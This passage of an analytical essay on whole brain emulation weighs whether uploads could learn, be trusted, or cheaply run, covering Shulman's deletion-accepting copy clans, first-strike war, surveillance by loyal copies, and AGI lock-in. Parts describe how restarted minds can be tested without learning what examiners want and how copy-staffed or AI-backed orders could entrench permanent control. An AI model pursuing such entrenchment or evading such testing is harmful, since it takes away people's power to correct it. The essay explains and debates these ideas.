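The uploads might also be unable to learn. Davidad expected that any process he knew of would produce uploads that could not form new memories, because nobody can yet model how synapses change with experience. Participants compared them to H.M., a patient who lost the ability to form lasting memories. One guessed that a mathematics olympiad medallist, uploaded on the way into the exam, would still do well. A commenter replied that the medallist had done most of the hard thinking during the months of study beforehand. By the same reasoning, an upload of a great physicist could explain the physics it already knew but would not write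 groundbreaking papers.

If the commenter is right, a team of such uploads could live through all 4,000 years of Salamon's lead and still have no more experience to draw on than a team on its first day at work. The work might still be possible if people could break hard problems into pieces small enough for minds that forget, an idea known as factored cognition. Davidad was unsure whether hard problems could be broken up this way.

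Yudkowsky doubted the plan even if the uploads could learn. In the comments on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, he guessed that ordinary alignment researchers given a hundred years would settle on a plausible idea that did not work, and that everyone would then die. Another commenter thought a hundred years would be enough, provided the problem had a solution. Neither gave evidence. Their disagreement matters to the argument about leads because a four-year lead would give uploads running at 25 times human speed a hundred subjective years. If Yudkowsky is right, that time would mostly delay the mistake.

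Yudkowsky did see promise in uploading as a way to make the researchers more intelligent. But that would mean altering their minds, and Salamon had warned that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. Relying more on upgrades would therefore make it less certain that the researchers were still the people the project chose. Davidad himself said in the comments that he was no longer pursuing uploading, partly because he did not think it would save the world.

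Some supporters have since looked for a way to avoid scanning a brain. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 post, proposes training an AI to imitate a particular person closely enough to approximate an upload. According to the post, the biggest obstacle is keeping the model from having to predict the world around the person as well, which would require a very carefully constructed training environment. The result would still be AI built from scratch, so there would be less reason to expect human motives from it than from a true emulation.

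### Could anyone trust an upload?

Being human does not make someone safe with great power. *3. Uploading* criticises the assumption that humans are automatically aligned with human values. A perfect copy of a kind person should be kind at first, but a person who behaves well among equals might behave differently as one of the fastest minds in the world.

Destructive scanning would also leave fewer candidates to choose from. One critic of davidad's plan expected the few volunteers to be unusual and possibly fanatical. Others replied that mountaineers and explorers have accepted a high risk of death, and that people already dying would have less to lose.

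Emulating more people would make the project less dependent on any one of them. In a discussion of *A world of competing human emulations is a world I would actually want to live in*, a supporter suggests emulating more than ten people at first and eventually perhaps everyone, so that a few bad people would do less harm. An opponent asks what would happen if a rival company or government gave up human-like minds to get more intelligent ones. The supporter's suggestion also fits poorly with Salamon's example, in which a single project gets far ahead and decides whom to upload.

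Yudkowsky has worried that even well-chosen people may not stay good under conditions no human has experienced. A fast upload, for example, might spend centuries with the same few colleagues while the outside world seemed almost to stand still. The economist James Miller was more optimistic in *Singularity Rising*, another book excerpted in *brain emulation*. He argued that brains are extremely robust, since people survive blows to the head, parasites and floods of strange information and still think much as before. But he conceded that moving a brain to a computer might alter it in ways that brains never evolved to withstand.

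Miller's examples are more convincing for thinking than for learning. People who lose a good deal of brain tissue can often still talk and reason. Learning and mood are easier to disturb. Common antidepressants change how people process emotion, and sedatives such as benzodiazepines interfere with memory, as does lack of sleep. The 2026 memo argues from such cases that an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might seem normal at first and then drift, as a person might after years on a drug. It would still be recognisably the same person, but its personality would have changed. This is only an analogy, but it suggests that an upload could convince old friends in a short conversation and still become untrustworthy later.

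Shulman (2012) warns in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* that productive but unstable emulations may arrive before trustworthy ones, and that a business or state that waited for trustworthy ones could lose its lead.

The main answer to these worries is to test uploads and restart them from saved states. Unlike a person, a restarted upload remembers nothing of earlier tests, so it cannot learn from them what the examiners want. The examiners can change one detail, run the same mind again and compare what it does.

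But a test shows only how an upload behaves while the test lasts. To find out whether an upload stays trustworthy through a hundred subjective years, a project would have to run a copy for that long. This would take about five weeks at a thousandfold speedup, but 20 calendar years at a fivefold speedup, which is five times Salamon's four-year lead. The project could instead restart its researchers every subjective year and leave them notes from their predecessors. That would limit how far they could drift, but they would lose anything they had learned but not written down.

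Testing may also wrong the uploads. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that acceptable AI development must avoid both mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration and creating systems that threaten humanity. In their thought experiment "Emma the Emulation", a company has emulated flies, mice and monkeys and is preparing to emulate a human. It expects to fix the upload's mental faults by trial and error, adjusting the wiring and other settings until the mind works. Each failed version might be a person who woke up confused or in distress. A company that took this seriously would run fewer tests and have to trust its uploads on weaker evidence.

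## The case that groups of identical copies would take control

A company could test its uploads much more freely if they did not mind deletion. In his 2010 paper, Shulman argues, without a formal model, that superorganisms, groups of related uploads whose members accept deletion, would have such large advantages that they would come to make up most of the population. In 2011 he said that uploads probably would not arrive before AI, and that he was exploring what would follow if they did.

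### What a group gains when its members accept deletion

The simplest gain comes from the fresh copies described earlier, which start a short job at peak alertness and end when the job does. Longer jobs need a second saved state. Suppose a programmer needs a week to learn a large body of code before she can repair it. Her group has one copy do the reading, saves her again once she is rested, and starts a new copy from that state for each repair, so the reading is done only once. A self-concerned upload, who cares mainly about her own survival, would rather escape than take one of these jobs.

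A larger gain could build up over time. A group could put a million copies of one member through different courses, test them all, start the next round from the best performer, and delete the rest to free their hardware. If each round raised output by 3 per cent, an invented figure, 24 rounds would double it. At a thousandfold speedup, a course lasting one subjective year takes about nine hours, so output would double in about nine days. At a fivefold speedup, doubling would take nearly five years. Real gains would probably shrink as the group used up the easy improvements. Some methods might work only on the mind the group had tested. Shulman thinks this would increase the group's advantage, since unrelated uploads could not use them.

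The group could check a saved state's loyalty with staged tests like those described earlier and by inspecting the running software. Experience might later change a copy's motives, so each copy would agree to end after a limited time, and a fresh copy from the same saved state would replace it. Any number of copies could then work together without contracts, because they would all want the same things and would have little time to develop other goals.

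Shared aims would also protect trade secrets. A firm that pays for training experiments must recover the cost, and pirates would gain more from a stolen worker than from any program on sale today. Courts could punish unlicensed copying, but Shulman expected enforcement to be very difficult, practically and ethically. A superorganism can decide how many copies to make. In the earlier accounting example, Ana's copies would earn about $1.16 billion a year above running costs if they stopped at 80,000 and kept pay at $22,500, and they could spend that money on more experiments. If they kept copying until pay fell to $8,000, they would earn nothing above costs.

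### Why an upload might agree to deletion

Shulman's first answer comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that psychological connection, rather than identity, is what matters in survival. Memories, intentions and the like link a person today to someone tomorrow, either directly or through a chain of overlapping connections. Parfit thought that perhaps any cause could produce this link, which would include a computer copying a file. If an operator deletes an upload in the evening and starts another copy from that morning's saved state, then on Parfit's view nearly everything that matters continues, and only that day's experiences are lost.

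Shulman also cites a survey of philosophers about Parfit's teletransporter, a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2013) reported that 36.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31.1 per cent the view that the traveller dies. When Bourget and Chalmers repeated the survey with a broader group in 2020, 40 per cent answered that the traveller dies and 35 per cent that the traveller survives. They also asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, which 54 per cent considered death and 28 per cent survival.

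Shulman points out that the teletransporter question is about a person's successors. The traveller's new body continues from the moment the old one ended, whereas a deleted worker would live on only through copies that had split off earlier. Someone could therefore be willing to use the teletransporter but refuse a job that ends in deletion.

A majority in favour is unnecessary, however, because a project could fill a city with copies of one person. That person need not hold any particular theory of identity. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country might do so a hundred million times, provided other copies remained to take up her commitments. He also explains how loyalty could grow from self-interest. If an upload is about to split into two copies and cares equally about both, since both will be her future self, she will want each to care about the other as much as about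 itself. She then has reason to train them that way before they diverge.

### How a small edge could become dominance

Today, a worker who is slightly less productive than her colleagues usually earns slightly less, but at subsistence wages the same difference can decide whether she survives. Suppose pay has fallen to a subsistence wage of $8,000 a year, and a superorganism then learns to do 10 per cent more work on the same machine. Each member now earns $8,800, and the group spends the extra $800 on renting more machines. Its expansion lowers pay for the old amount of work, and it can keep expanding until that pay reaches about $7,270. A self-concerned upload who still does the old amount of work is then about $730 a year short of subsistence, and she loses her machine if she has no savings.

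The superorganism's advantage would disappear if its rivals learned the method too. Many groups might then prosper together, although uploads that cared about their own survival would still lose if the method depended on accepting deletion.

A government could forbid mass deletion, but Shulman expects that a ban would slow its economic growth. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and the one that allows superorganisms doubles its output every four weeks while the other doubles every five. The first economy would be six times as large as the second after a year and about 37 times as large after two. The second country might drop its ban to keep up. If it did not, the first might become strong enough to disarm it. The very high growth rates in this argument come from Hanson. If the two economies doubled every four and five years instead, the sixfold gap would take 52 years to open,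 leaving much more time to negotiate.

### A war that a superorganism could accept

Shulman then imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first completely destroys the other, but retaliation destroys 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants.

If the attacker's citizens are self-concerned, each of them must compare their current life with a one-in-ten chance of living in the country that won. An attack makes sense only to someone who expects life after victory to be more than ten times as good, so most people would refuse.

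A superorganism would judge the war by its effect on the group. If it started with a billion members, it would have 100 million left, along with its saved states and whatever it could capture. If it could double every month, it would return to a billion in a little more than three months, and it would have removed its rival for good. Shulman writes that losing 90 per cent of the members would be no worse for such a group than its everyday deletions.

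The recovery could take much longer, because weapons that destroy nine-tenths of a population would probably wreck factories and power stations too. The group would also need a reason to want its rival gone, and its members' willingness to die for it isn't one. But if both powers were superorganisms that feared each other, each would have a reason to strike first.

Backups complicate the comparison, because a self-concerned upload with a recent backup in a safe place could also survive the war, if the survivors chose to use hardware to restart her. Backups therefore make the war less frightening for ordinary uploads too, but they also make it harder to win, since an attacker would have to find every hidden copy of its enemy. Shulman leaves out this difficulty by assuming that the first strike destroys the other power completely.

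### A single ruler or endless competition

Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might turn against them. A ruler with uploads could staff the army, the police and the civil service with copies of a few saved states, and replace each copy before its loyalty changed. Shulman suggests that the ruler might assign one such copy to watch each of the other residents. If the watchers ran at the same speed as the residents, they would use half of the country's computing power. A country competing with freer neighbours could hardly spare that much, but a world government could.

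Shulman described one route to world government in his 2008 debate with Hanson. In it, a state that controls much of the world's computing hardware scans only skilled people whose loyalty it trusts. It gives their copies its server farms and military robots, sets many of the copies to improving emulation, and uses the results to extend its control over everyone else. His 2010 paper adds a peaceful route, in which rival superorganisms enforce treaties through joint inspection teams of copies from each side and gradually merge into a single order.

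Either route could end in a singleton. According to Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, its powers include preventing any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside. Shulman concludes that superorganisms make a singleton easier to create, which raises one great risk and lowers another. The risk it raises is permanent tyranny, because copies that can enforce a democratic constitution can enforce a dictatorship just as well.

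Groups of identical copies would also lower the risk of the endless competition Bostrom had warned about. If groups that fell behind lost their hardware, they might have to adopt any change to their members' minds that raised output, even one that made insanity or a loss of values more likely. Shulman added that the contest could continue in space, where colonists who spent almost everything on spreading faster would overtake those who stopped to live well. A singleton could forbid both the harmful changes and the race to spread. Shulman did not estimate whether this benefit would outweigh the added risk. He advised people to choose and test the first uploads for benevolence, because the groups that later took control might descend from them.

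*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman, examined how long such an order could last. It was mainly about AI able to do everything people can, but some of its methods would work with uploads. A government could store its founders' minds with error correction to keep the files from decaying. For hard decisions, it could restart several copies, brief each one differently, and have them debate. Minds newly restored from a saved state could supervise staff who needed years of experience. The three thought it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to, and that one with uncontested power could last for millions of years. They did not predict that anyone would do this.

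### Would copies stay loyal to one another?

Hanson had raised objections in 2008, before the paper appeared. He expected investors to choose the first people to be scanned based on their sanity and earning power, so he saw little reason to expect fanatical loyalty. He also observed that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. Shulman replied that any government that understood what uploads would do to the balance of power would take over a private project. He added that even an owner who cared only about profit might prefer copies who could keep to a cartel, since a cartel earns more.

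The comparison with twins fits copies that run for years better than copies that run for an afternoon, because twins have led separate lives since birth and copies restarted this morning have been apart for only a few hours. Even perfectly similar copies may still come into conflict, since two identical people who each care most about themselves will both want the last available machine. A reader commenting on *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson's October 2011 reply, noted that shared values are not enough, because the members have to value the group above their own lives.

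In his reply, Hanson argued that most of the gains Shulman described do not require that kind of devotion, because property rights and contracts would mostly be enough. An upload could agree before copying itself that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay its way. Uploads would need property law anyway to stop one clan from robbing or enslaving another, and applying the same law within a clan would cost little more.

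This is a serious objection to the claim that superorganisms would outcompete everyone else. In Hanson's own forecast, short-lived copies do most of the work, and they do it under ordinary contracts. If contracts deliver the same output, devotion to the group adds little. But the contracts must still hold when a copy is due to be ended and would rather live. In 2008 Shulman gave the example of millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, whom Google is about to evict from its servers because their programming language is out of date. If they resist, they will find allies among the many other uploads who expect the same treatment, and the owners may lose everything. If they submit, somebody has a way to control millions of minds and could use it to seize the world.

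Hanson answered that ordinary people in many societies had accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of the old, and that most of those societies were not totalitarian. He added that owners could prevent a revolt by replacing old versions gradually, keeping copies with the same skill on widely separated hardware, and training each clan in several trades so that it would outlast any one trade. These measures might well let a firm evict its workers without giving it an army. But Hanson also proposed that other copies of Alice could own the machines and switch her off. If a clan's members did that to one another without a fight, the clan would look much like a superorganism.

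### How large a superorganism could grow

Hanson also objected that values are more unified in small units than in large ones, both in nature and in human organisations. The parts of one brain share more of their values than the members of a family do, and a firm's employees share more than a nation's citizens. He added that when the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may drift apart, and finding and correcting every difference could take a lot of resources.

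Restarting every copy from one saved state would prevent that drift, but the group would lose much of what its members learned. If one copy spends ten years designing chips and another spends ten years running hospitals, there may be no easy way to merge them into a single mind that knows both jobs. A group that always restarts from one version has to choose a generalist, who will be worse at each job than a specialist. It could instead keep a separate saved state for each job, but it would have to test each one, and the specialists' values could diverge during their training.

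Restarts therefore work best for jobs that a copy can learn once and then repeat, such as guarding a building or checking records. They are less useful for researchers and leaders, who need to keep learning. Supervisors restarted from a saved state might stop them from doing anything disastrous, but *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that these supervisors may not be able to judge every decision by someone who knows far more.

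Hanson also doubted that anyone could make human minds much more loyal without losing something else, perhaps mental agility, because evolution has already adapted people to work in loyal teams. This is a guess, but an upload project could test it by comparing the work of its most loyal copies with that of the others.

Hanson later added a historical argument. Farming societies relied heavily on family clans, whose members had strong reasons to cooperate. According to *Cooperate or Specialize*, industrial economies had to suppress those clans because they favoured relatives over better-qualified strangers and discouraged people from moving to new cities and jobs. He expects firms run by uploads to be even more wary of copy clans.

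The comparison is only partly convincing. A family firm may have to employ a lazy cousin, but a copy of the best accountant is an excellent accountant. The clan would face the family firm's problem of employing people poorly suited to their jobs if it gave her copies work in surgery or engineering. Hanson accepts that all the workers in one trade might be copies of a single, intensely trained upload, and that this would help them cooperate somewhat better, but he sees no reason for it to produce much more unity across the whole economy.

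Shulman's productivity argument implies that large copy clans are likely in an unregulated market, and that they would have some reason to favour members who accept deletion. It does not show that a single clan would take control, because an economy could contain hundreds of them, each dominating its own trade and buying what it needed from the others. How that would turn out is uncertain. Shulman called his paper a very brief sketch. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), a talk about AI, Beren Millidge described the similar case of trillions of competing AIs as "still fairly underexplored".

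A government would lose less than a business by relying on copies of one loyal person, because an army or a police force needs reliable obedience more than a wide range of talents. It could fill its security forces with copies made from a few tested saved states and leave many rival clans to run the economy. A singleton is therefore more likely to come from a government with a military lead than from a clan that outcompetes everyone in the market.

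## The case that emulation would add little or make AI more dangerous

Hanson's labour market, Salamon's safety team and Shulman's copied police force all need uploads that somebody can afford to run. Critics doubt that anyone could afford many, because they expect an upload to cost far more than a person or an AI doing the same work. A separate objection is that, even if uploads turned out to be cheap, the research might help AI developers long before it produced one.

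### What an upload would cost to run

The 2026 memo estimates the cost in detail. Its author worked with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, but says the ideas are their own. Claude mostly wrote the appendices, which contain the calculations behind the chip count and which the author calls less polished than the main text.

The memo uses a brain model from Zanichelli and colleagues, which divides each neuron into five electrical compartments and lets each synapse strengthen or weaken briefly with use. Updating every part 10,000 times a second would require about 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> arithmetic operations a second, or about 200,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. Synapses account for 98 per cent of the work, and nearly all of it is wasted, because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average. If a program updated each synapse only when a signal reached it, about 5,000 chips could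 do the arithmetic.

Memory then becomes the limit. The brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and the chips have to store the state of every one, including idle ones. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The table applies the memo's storage assumptions to three levels of detail (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

| Stored for each synapse | Bytes per synapse | Whole brain | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
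| Its target and its strength | 6 | 1.0 petabytes | 13,000 |
| Also its short-term changes | 10 | 1.7 petabytes | 21,000 |
| Also what it needs for long-term learning | about 20 | 3.5 petabytes | 44,000 |

The memo's central figure is 20,000 chips, in a range of 10,000 to 40,000. To get from 40,000 to 20,000, engineers would have to leave out very roughly the weaker half of the synapses, and nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation would still work properly without them.

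Renting 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each costs $40,000 an hour. A senior knowledge worker costs about $200 an hour, so an upload running at human speed would be 200 times as expensive. At five times human speed, roughly the most the memo's author expects from current hardware, each hour of thought would cost $8,000, or 40 times the worker's rate. At these prices, uploads would not undercut biological accountants. The earlier accounting example assumed that a copy of Ana cost $8,000 a year to run, but at $40,000 an hour, a 2,000-hour working year would cost $80 million.

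The comparison with AI is worse for the upload. The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, or about 200 copies of a future model that needed 100 chips. By the memo's estimate, a 2,000-word document would cost a few cents from an AI model, whereas an upload would need several hours at $40,000 an hour, or about a million times as much. That exaggerates the gap, since a model that reasons at length before it writes produces far more text than the reader sees. But even if it produced a hundred times as much text, the upload would still cost about 10,000 times more.

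There would also be very few uploads. The memo relies on a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. One per cent of them could run 20 uploads, which is too few for even small-scale policing.

These prices would not rule out a small team doing unusually important work. Running fifty uploads for four years, as in one version of Salamon's example, would cost about $70 billion, which a rich government could afford. But the same money would pay about 44,000 skilled people over the same period. To choose the uploads, the government would have to believe that fifty minds with 20 subjective years each could do something the larger group could not.

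### How the cost could fall

Simpler models of neurons would reduce the total computation only a little, because neurons account for little of the arithmetic and even less of the memory. The savings per neuron can be large. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the simplest models that still fire like neurons need 4 to 40 operations per millisecond of activity, while models that track the flow of ions can need more than a thousand. Simpler synapses would save more overall, but even the emulation in the first row of the table would need 13,000 chips, and an upload built that way could not form lasting memories.

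A faithful emulation might need more detail than the memo assumes. The memo's brain model leaves out glia, the brain's main cells besides neurons, and the slower chemical signals that adjust how whole circuits behave. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates ran from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> operations a second, depending on the level of detail, and Zanichelli and colleagues say nobody yet knows which level is enough.

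Cheaper chips are more likely to lower the cost of running an upload, although memory has improved more slowly than processing. Zanichelli and colleagues compare a leading supercomputer from 2004 with one from 2024. Processing power rose about 42,000-fold, but memory rose only 540-fold, doubling about every 2.2 years. If the cost of running an upload halved at that rate, an upload at human speed would match the $200-an-hour worker in about 17 years, and one at five times human speed would do so in about 12. AI would also become cheaper over those years.

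The largest savings might come from compression. AI developers often train a small network to reproduce what a larger one does, and they might do the same with an upload. The memo's author guesses that a few seconds of a person's behaviour would be fairly cheap to copy this way, but is much less confident that this holds for how someone's memories and beliefs change over months. Engineers might have to run the full upload for years to produce enough examples of these changes. The upload would have to live through those years, and each subjective year at human speed would cost about $350 million.

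Some estimates suggest a lot of room for compression. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, considered it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second are enough to perform tasks as well as a brain. Carlsmith found anything from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> plausible and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> are needed. A commenter who later spent a few months on the question, using different sources, also arrived at about 10<sup>15</sup>, though only for what the brain does over a few seconds. The memo's figure, even after all its reductions, is 300 to 1,000 times that.

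An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second when it runs an ordinary neural network. If a compressed upload needed no more than that and fitted into the chip's memory, it could run for $2 an hour, a hundredth of what the worker costs, and uploads would be as cheap as Hanson supposed.

There are two problems with this. Carlsmith warns that memory is a separate constraint, and storing a two-byte number for each synapse would fill more than 4,000 chips. The estimate also covers any software that can do the brain's work, not just software that reproduces a particular person. If 10<sup>15</sup> operations are enough, AI built from scratch can be cheap to run too, and its designers can leave out whatever they don't need, while a compressed upload would have to keep the habits and memories that make it a particular person. According to the memo, the brain also evolved within the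 limits of chemistry and much of it does jobs other than abstract thought, so a faithful copy would inherit its inefficiencies.

Compression could therefore make uploads cheaper than biological workers without making them competitive with AI. Customers would choose an upload only when they wanted a human, or one particular human. A ruler who trusted one loyal officer more than any AI might pay for copies of that officer. A project that wanted humans in charge of AI might also pay for uploads, although the memo's author doubts that an upload would be more trustworthy than a well-tested AI.

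### How partial emulations could help AI developers

The essay against emulation research accepts that a true upload would be very helpful and might even save humanity from AI. It objects to the research because of what researchers would discover on the way. The argument has four premises.

1. Researchers cannot get from nothing to a whole emulation in one step. They will first learn to emulate parts of the brain, or some of its functions.
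2. Some of those partial emulations will capture what makes human brains powerful, without capturing what makes people humane.
3. AI developers will learn about them and use them.
4. Faster progress in AI makes human extinction more likely.

If all four are true, emulation research does harm until it completely succeeds. The author thinks that solving 5 to 95 per cent of the problem would be quite bad, and that a project which makes progress will most likely end up in that range.

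The first premise is the easiest to accept. Parts of the brain differ in how hard they are to reach, how quickly they change and how well understood they are, so some will be emulated long before others. A partial emulation also doesn't have to resemble a mind. An accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count if it showed how neurons learn.

For the second premise, the author argues that ability is easier to recover than character. A project that cannot measure how synapses change over several days could use machine learning to find a substitute rule that makes the emulation learn well. The result might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then slowly become something else, as the substitute rule shaped what it learned. The project would have built a capable AI partly modeled on a human brain, and shown other developers how to do it.

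Copying a brain without trying to understand it might not avoid this, because tools that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of the cortex, which AI developers could study. Emulating only the fast electrical signals and leaving out learning would avoid revealing the brain's learning methods, but the author thinks an emulated person who worked properly for only a minute would be about as useful as existing language models. The author also doubts that any project could keep everything secret until the upload was finished.

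Bostrom made an earlier version of this argument in *Superintelligence*, and the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours summarises it in its profile *Whole brain emulation*. Data collected for emulation could teach researchers how the brain works and help them build neuromorphic AI, which borrows from the brain without copying any one person. Bostrom considered neuromorphic AI less safe than other kinds. He was concerned with which kind of AI people would build, while the essay focuses more on how soon they would build it. Neither harm occurs if developers reach human-level AI without using new brain research.

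### Whether AI would borrow much from the brain

The memo's author estimates that $100 million spent on emulation research before human-level AI would bring AI forward by about a day. The calculation, from one of the appendices that Claude mostly wrote, multiplies two guesses: that neuroscience contributes about 3 per cent of AI progress, and that $100 million is about 7 per cent of the world's annual spending on the relevant neuroscience. The result is 0.21 per cent of a year, or about 0.8 days. Lower and higher guesses give 0.2 days and 4 days. The number of years until human-level AI doesn't affect the result, because over a longer period neuroscience contributes more to AI progress in total, but the $100 million is a smaller share of the neuroscience done.

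The 3 per cent figure is based partly on the history of deep learning, the approach behind today's AI. The memo lists 20 major advances in the field. Neuroscience was a direct cause of two, the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks that recognise images. It had a weaker connection to five more and none to the other 13, which include the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Both of the advances that neuroscience directly caused date from 1989 or earlier, and developers have since built today's language models with little new help from brain research.

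This is good evidence about ordinary neuroscience, but the essay's reply is that little has spread from emulation to AI because emulation hasn't got very far. The danger would come from a project close to succeeding, which would look for exactly the mechanisms that ordinary neuroscience has failed to find. In the memo's calculation, a dollar spent on emulation is no more likely to reveal them than any other dollar spent on relevant neuroscience. If it were ten times as likely, the estimate would rise from one day to eight.

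The calculation is also for a small programme. By the same rule, $10 billion would bring AI forward by about 11 weeks, although the rule would hardly hold once emulation made up most of neuroscience. An average can hide a large risk as well. In one scenario in the memo, brain research has a 20 per cent chance per decade of making a discovery worth five years of AI progress. That averages out at one year per decade, but the actual gain in any decade would be either five years or nothing.

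Some investors are betting on such a discovery. Flourish, a start-up that designs AI inspired by the brain, has raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). The company hopes its AI will use much less power than language models. A Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'* adds that it wants to build systems that learn continuously. Flourish supports the third premise, since it shows that developers with money would use what emulation researchers found. It also means another $100 million would add less, because the search is already well funded.

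Tools from brain mapping can spread to AI development even when ideas do not. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* describes TensorStore, software that engineers wrote to store enormous brain images and that machine-learning developers now use widely. Better storage is a modest help to AI compared with knowing how brains learn, but it reached AI developers without requiring any emulation.

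Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher with an interest in neuroscience, takes the risk seriously but still supports part of the research. The Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* covers why brain-inspired methods might be the most plausible route to human-level AI. Byrnes expects that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could already build a brain-like AI, and that somebody probably would do so before anyone emulated a brain.

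But *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) considers wiring maps separately from the rest of the work on emulation. In Byrnes's theory, the cortex and a few other regions run general learning methods, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits, some of which give people their basic drives. A wiring map of the cortex shows mostly what one brain has learned and little about how it learned. A map of the specialised circuits would show much more about how they work. Mapping might therefore do more to explain why people care about one another than to help anyone build a powerful learner. Byrnes finds this argument slightly persuasive.

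The harm argument is therefore weakest against wiring maps and strongest against models of how synapses learn, but an upload needs both. Emulation research would be most dangerous if current AI methods stall, because developers would then have the strongest reason to borrow from the brain. Uploads would also have their best chance of arriving first in that case.

### What would still be worth doing

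80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that research on how to govern emulation could be important, but is unsure whether speeding up the technology would be good. Like Bostrom, it thinks emulation work would be most valuable if AI built from scratch is very dangerous and the work could change which technology arrives first. It says it knows of nobody working full time on whether to pursue emulation at all.

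The memo's author thinks governments might instead have time to build and use uploads if they agreed to halt AI development because it had become too dangerous. The author puts the chance that this happens and uploads are useful at about 1 per cent, and assumes that getting uploads before the halt collapsed would then lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points.

Spending $100 million in advance might shorten a 12-month effort to build uploads by about nine days. Those days matter only if the halt would otherwise have collapsed during them. That is most likely if the halt has about a one in 12 chance of collapsing each month. It then has a 37 per cent chance of lasting the year and about a 2.5 per cent chance of collapsing within any nine days, and multiplying the two gives about 0.9 per cent. The author uses 0.3 per cent because the timing is unlikely to be so convenient. Multiplying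 1 per cent by 0.3 per cent by ten percentage points gives a reduction in risk of 0.0003 percentage points, or three in a million.

The same $100 million brings AI forward by about a day, which the author calls negligible, but the benefit is tiny too. If one more year to prepare for AI would lower the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.14 percentage points, the harm from losing a day would outweigh the benefit of the nine days. Many people who worry about AI would expect a year to lower the risk by more than that. These inputs are all guesses, but on the memo's own figures the case for funding emulation is weaker than its author suggests.

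Work on the law and ethics of uploads would be useful even if both objections were right. Uploads could still arrive after human-level AI, perhaps because AI systems finished the research, and somebody would have to decide who may copy or delete them. Legal and ethical work also reveals nothing about how brains learn. Even expensive uploads might matter to people who want to outlive their bodies and, in the longer run, to a society that wants human minds to help settle its values. The memo sets those later uses aside.

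Maps of the brain's drives might help make AI safer much sooner than emulation could. Developers now train language models partly on people's approval of their answers, which shapes what the models do but may not give them good motives. Marblestone and Payne argue in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that the circuits behind reward, self-control and social behaviour could offer clues about what to reward in an AI. The largest detailed maps of mammalian brains cover about a cubic millimetre of cortex and leave out those deeper circuits. Researchers could map them without emulating anybody, but would need further experiments to find out what the circuits do. Nobody has yet shown that an AI trained using such clues would behave better.

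## Could emulation arrive before human-level AI?

Mapping a few of the brain's drives is a much smaller job than copying a person. The first premise of the hopeful argument holds only if somebody emulates a whole human brain before anyone builds human-level AI.

Hanson thought in 1994 that emulation could arrive before human-level AI because people can copy a brain if they understand its small parts, whereas designing a mind might be one of the hardest tasks they ever face. He believed researchers could find good enough rules for how the parts behave, because physics and chemistry act locally, so each part responds only to what reaches it. Brains also keep working despite small disturbances, so the rules need not be exact. He conceded that the rules might still be hard to find.

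The argument therefore depends on two guesses: that the brain's parts are fairly easy to understand, and that nobody can build a mind without understanding minds. There is now a good deal of evidence about both.

### What researchers have mapped, recorded and modelled

Researchers need recordings from living brains as well as a wiring map to set the parameters of a brain model. The table draws mainly on the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues.

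| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once | What models cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | About ten complete maps | About 150 | Crawling towards a chemical, with 136 neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | More than 70,000 | Single reflexes, such as holding position in a current |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Tens of thousands | Whole brain in simplified form, tested on feeding and grooming |
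| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | Parts of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | A cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | About 100 | Simplified neurons with guessed wiring |

Most of the larger recordings lose detail because they track calcium, which changes more slowly than a neuron's electrical signals. In zebrafish, the method is about a hundred times too slow to follow the fastest neurons. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once.

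The most discouraging case is the roundworm, which nobody has emulated even though researchers published its wiring forty years ago, in 1986. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, blames a lack of recordings, which are hard to make because the worm twists so much as it crawls that software loses track of its cells. The wiring map also omits some of the ways neurons communicate. When one team stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the response across 23,433 pairs of cells, signals often didn't follow the mapped routes, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with.

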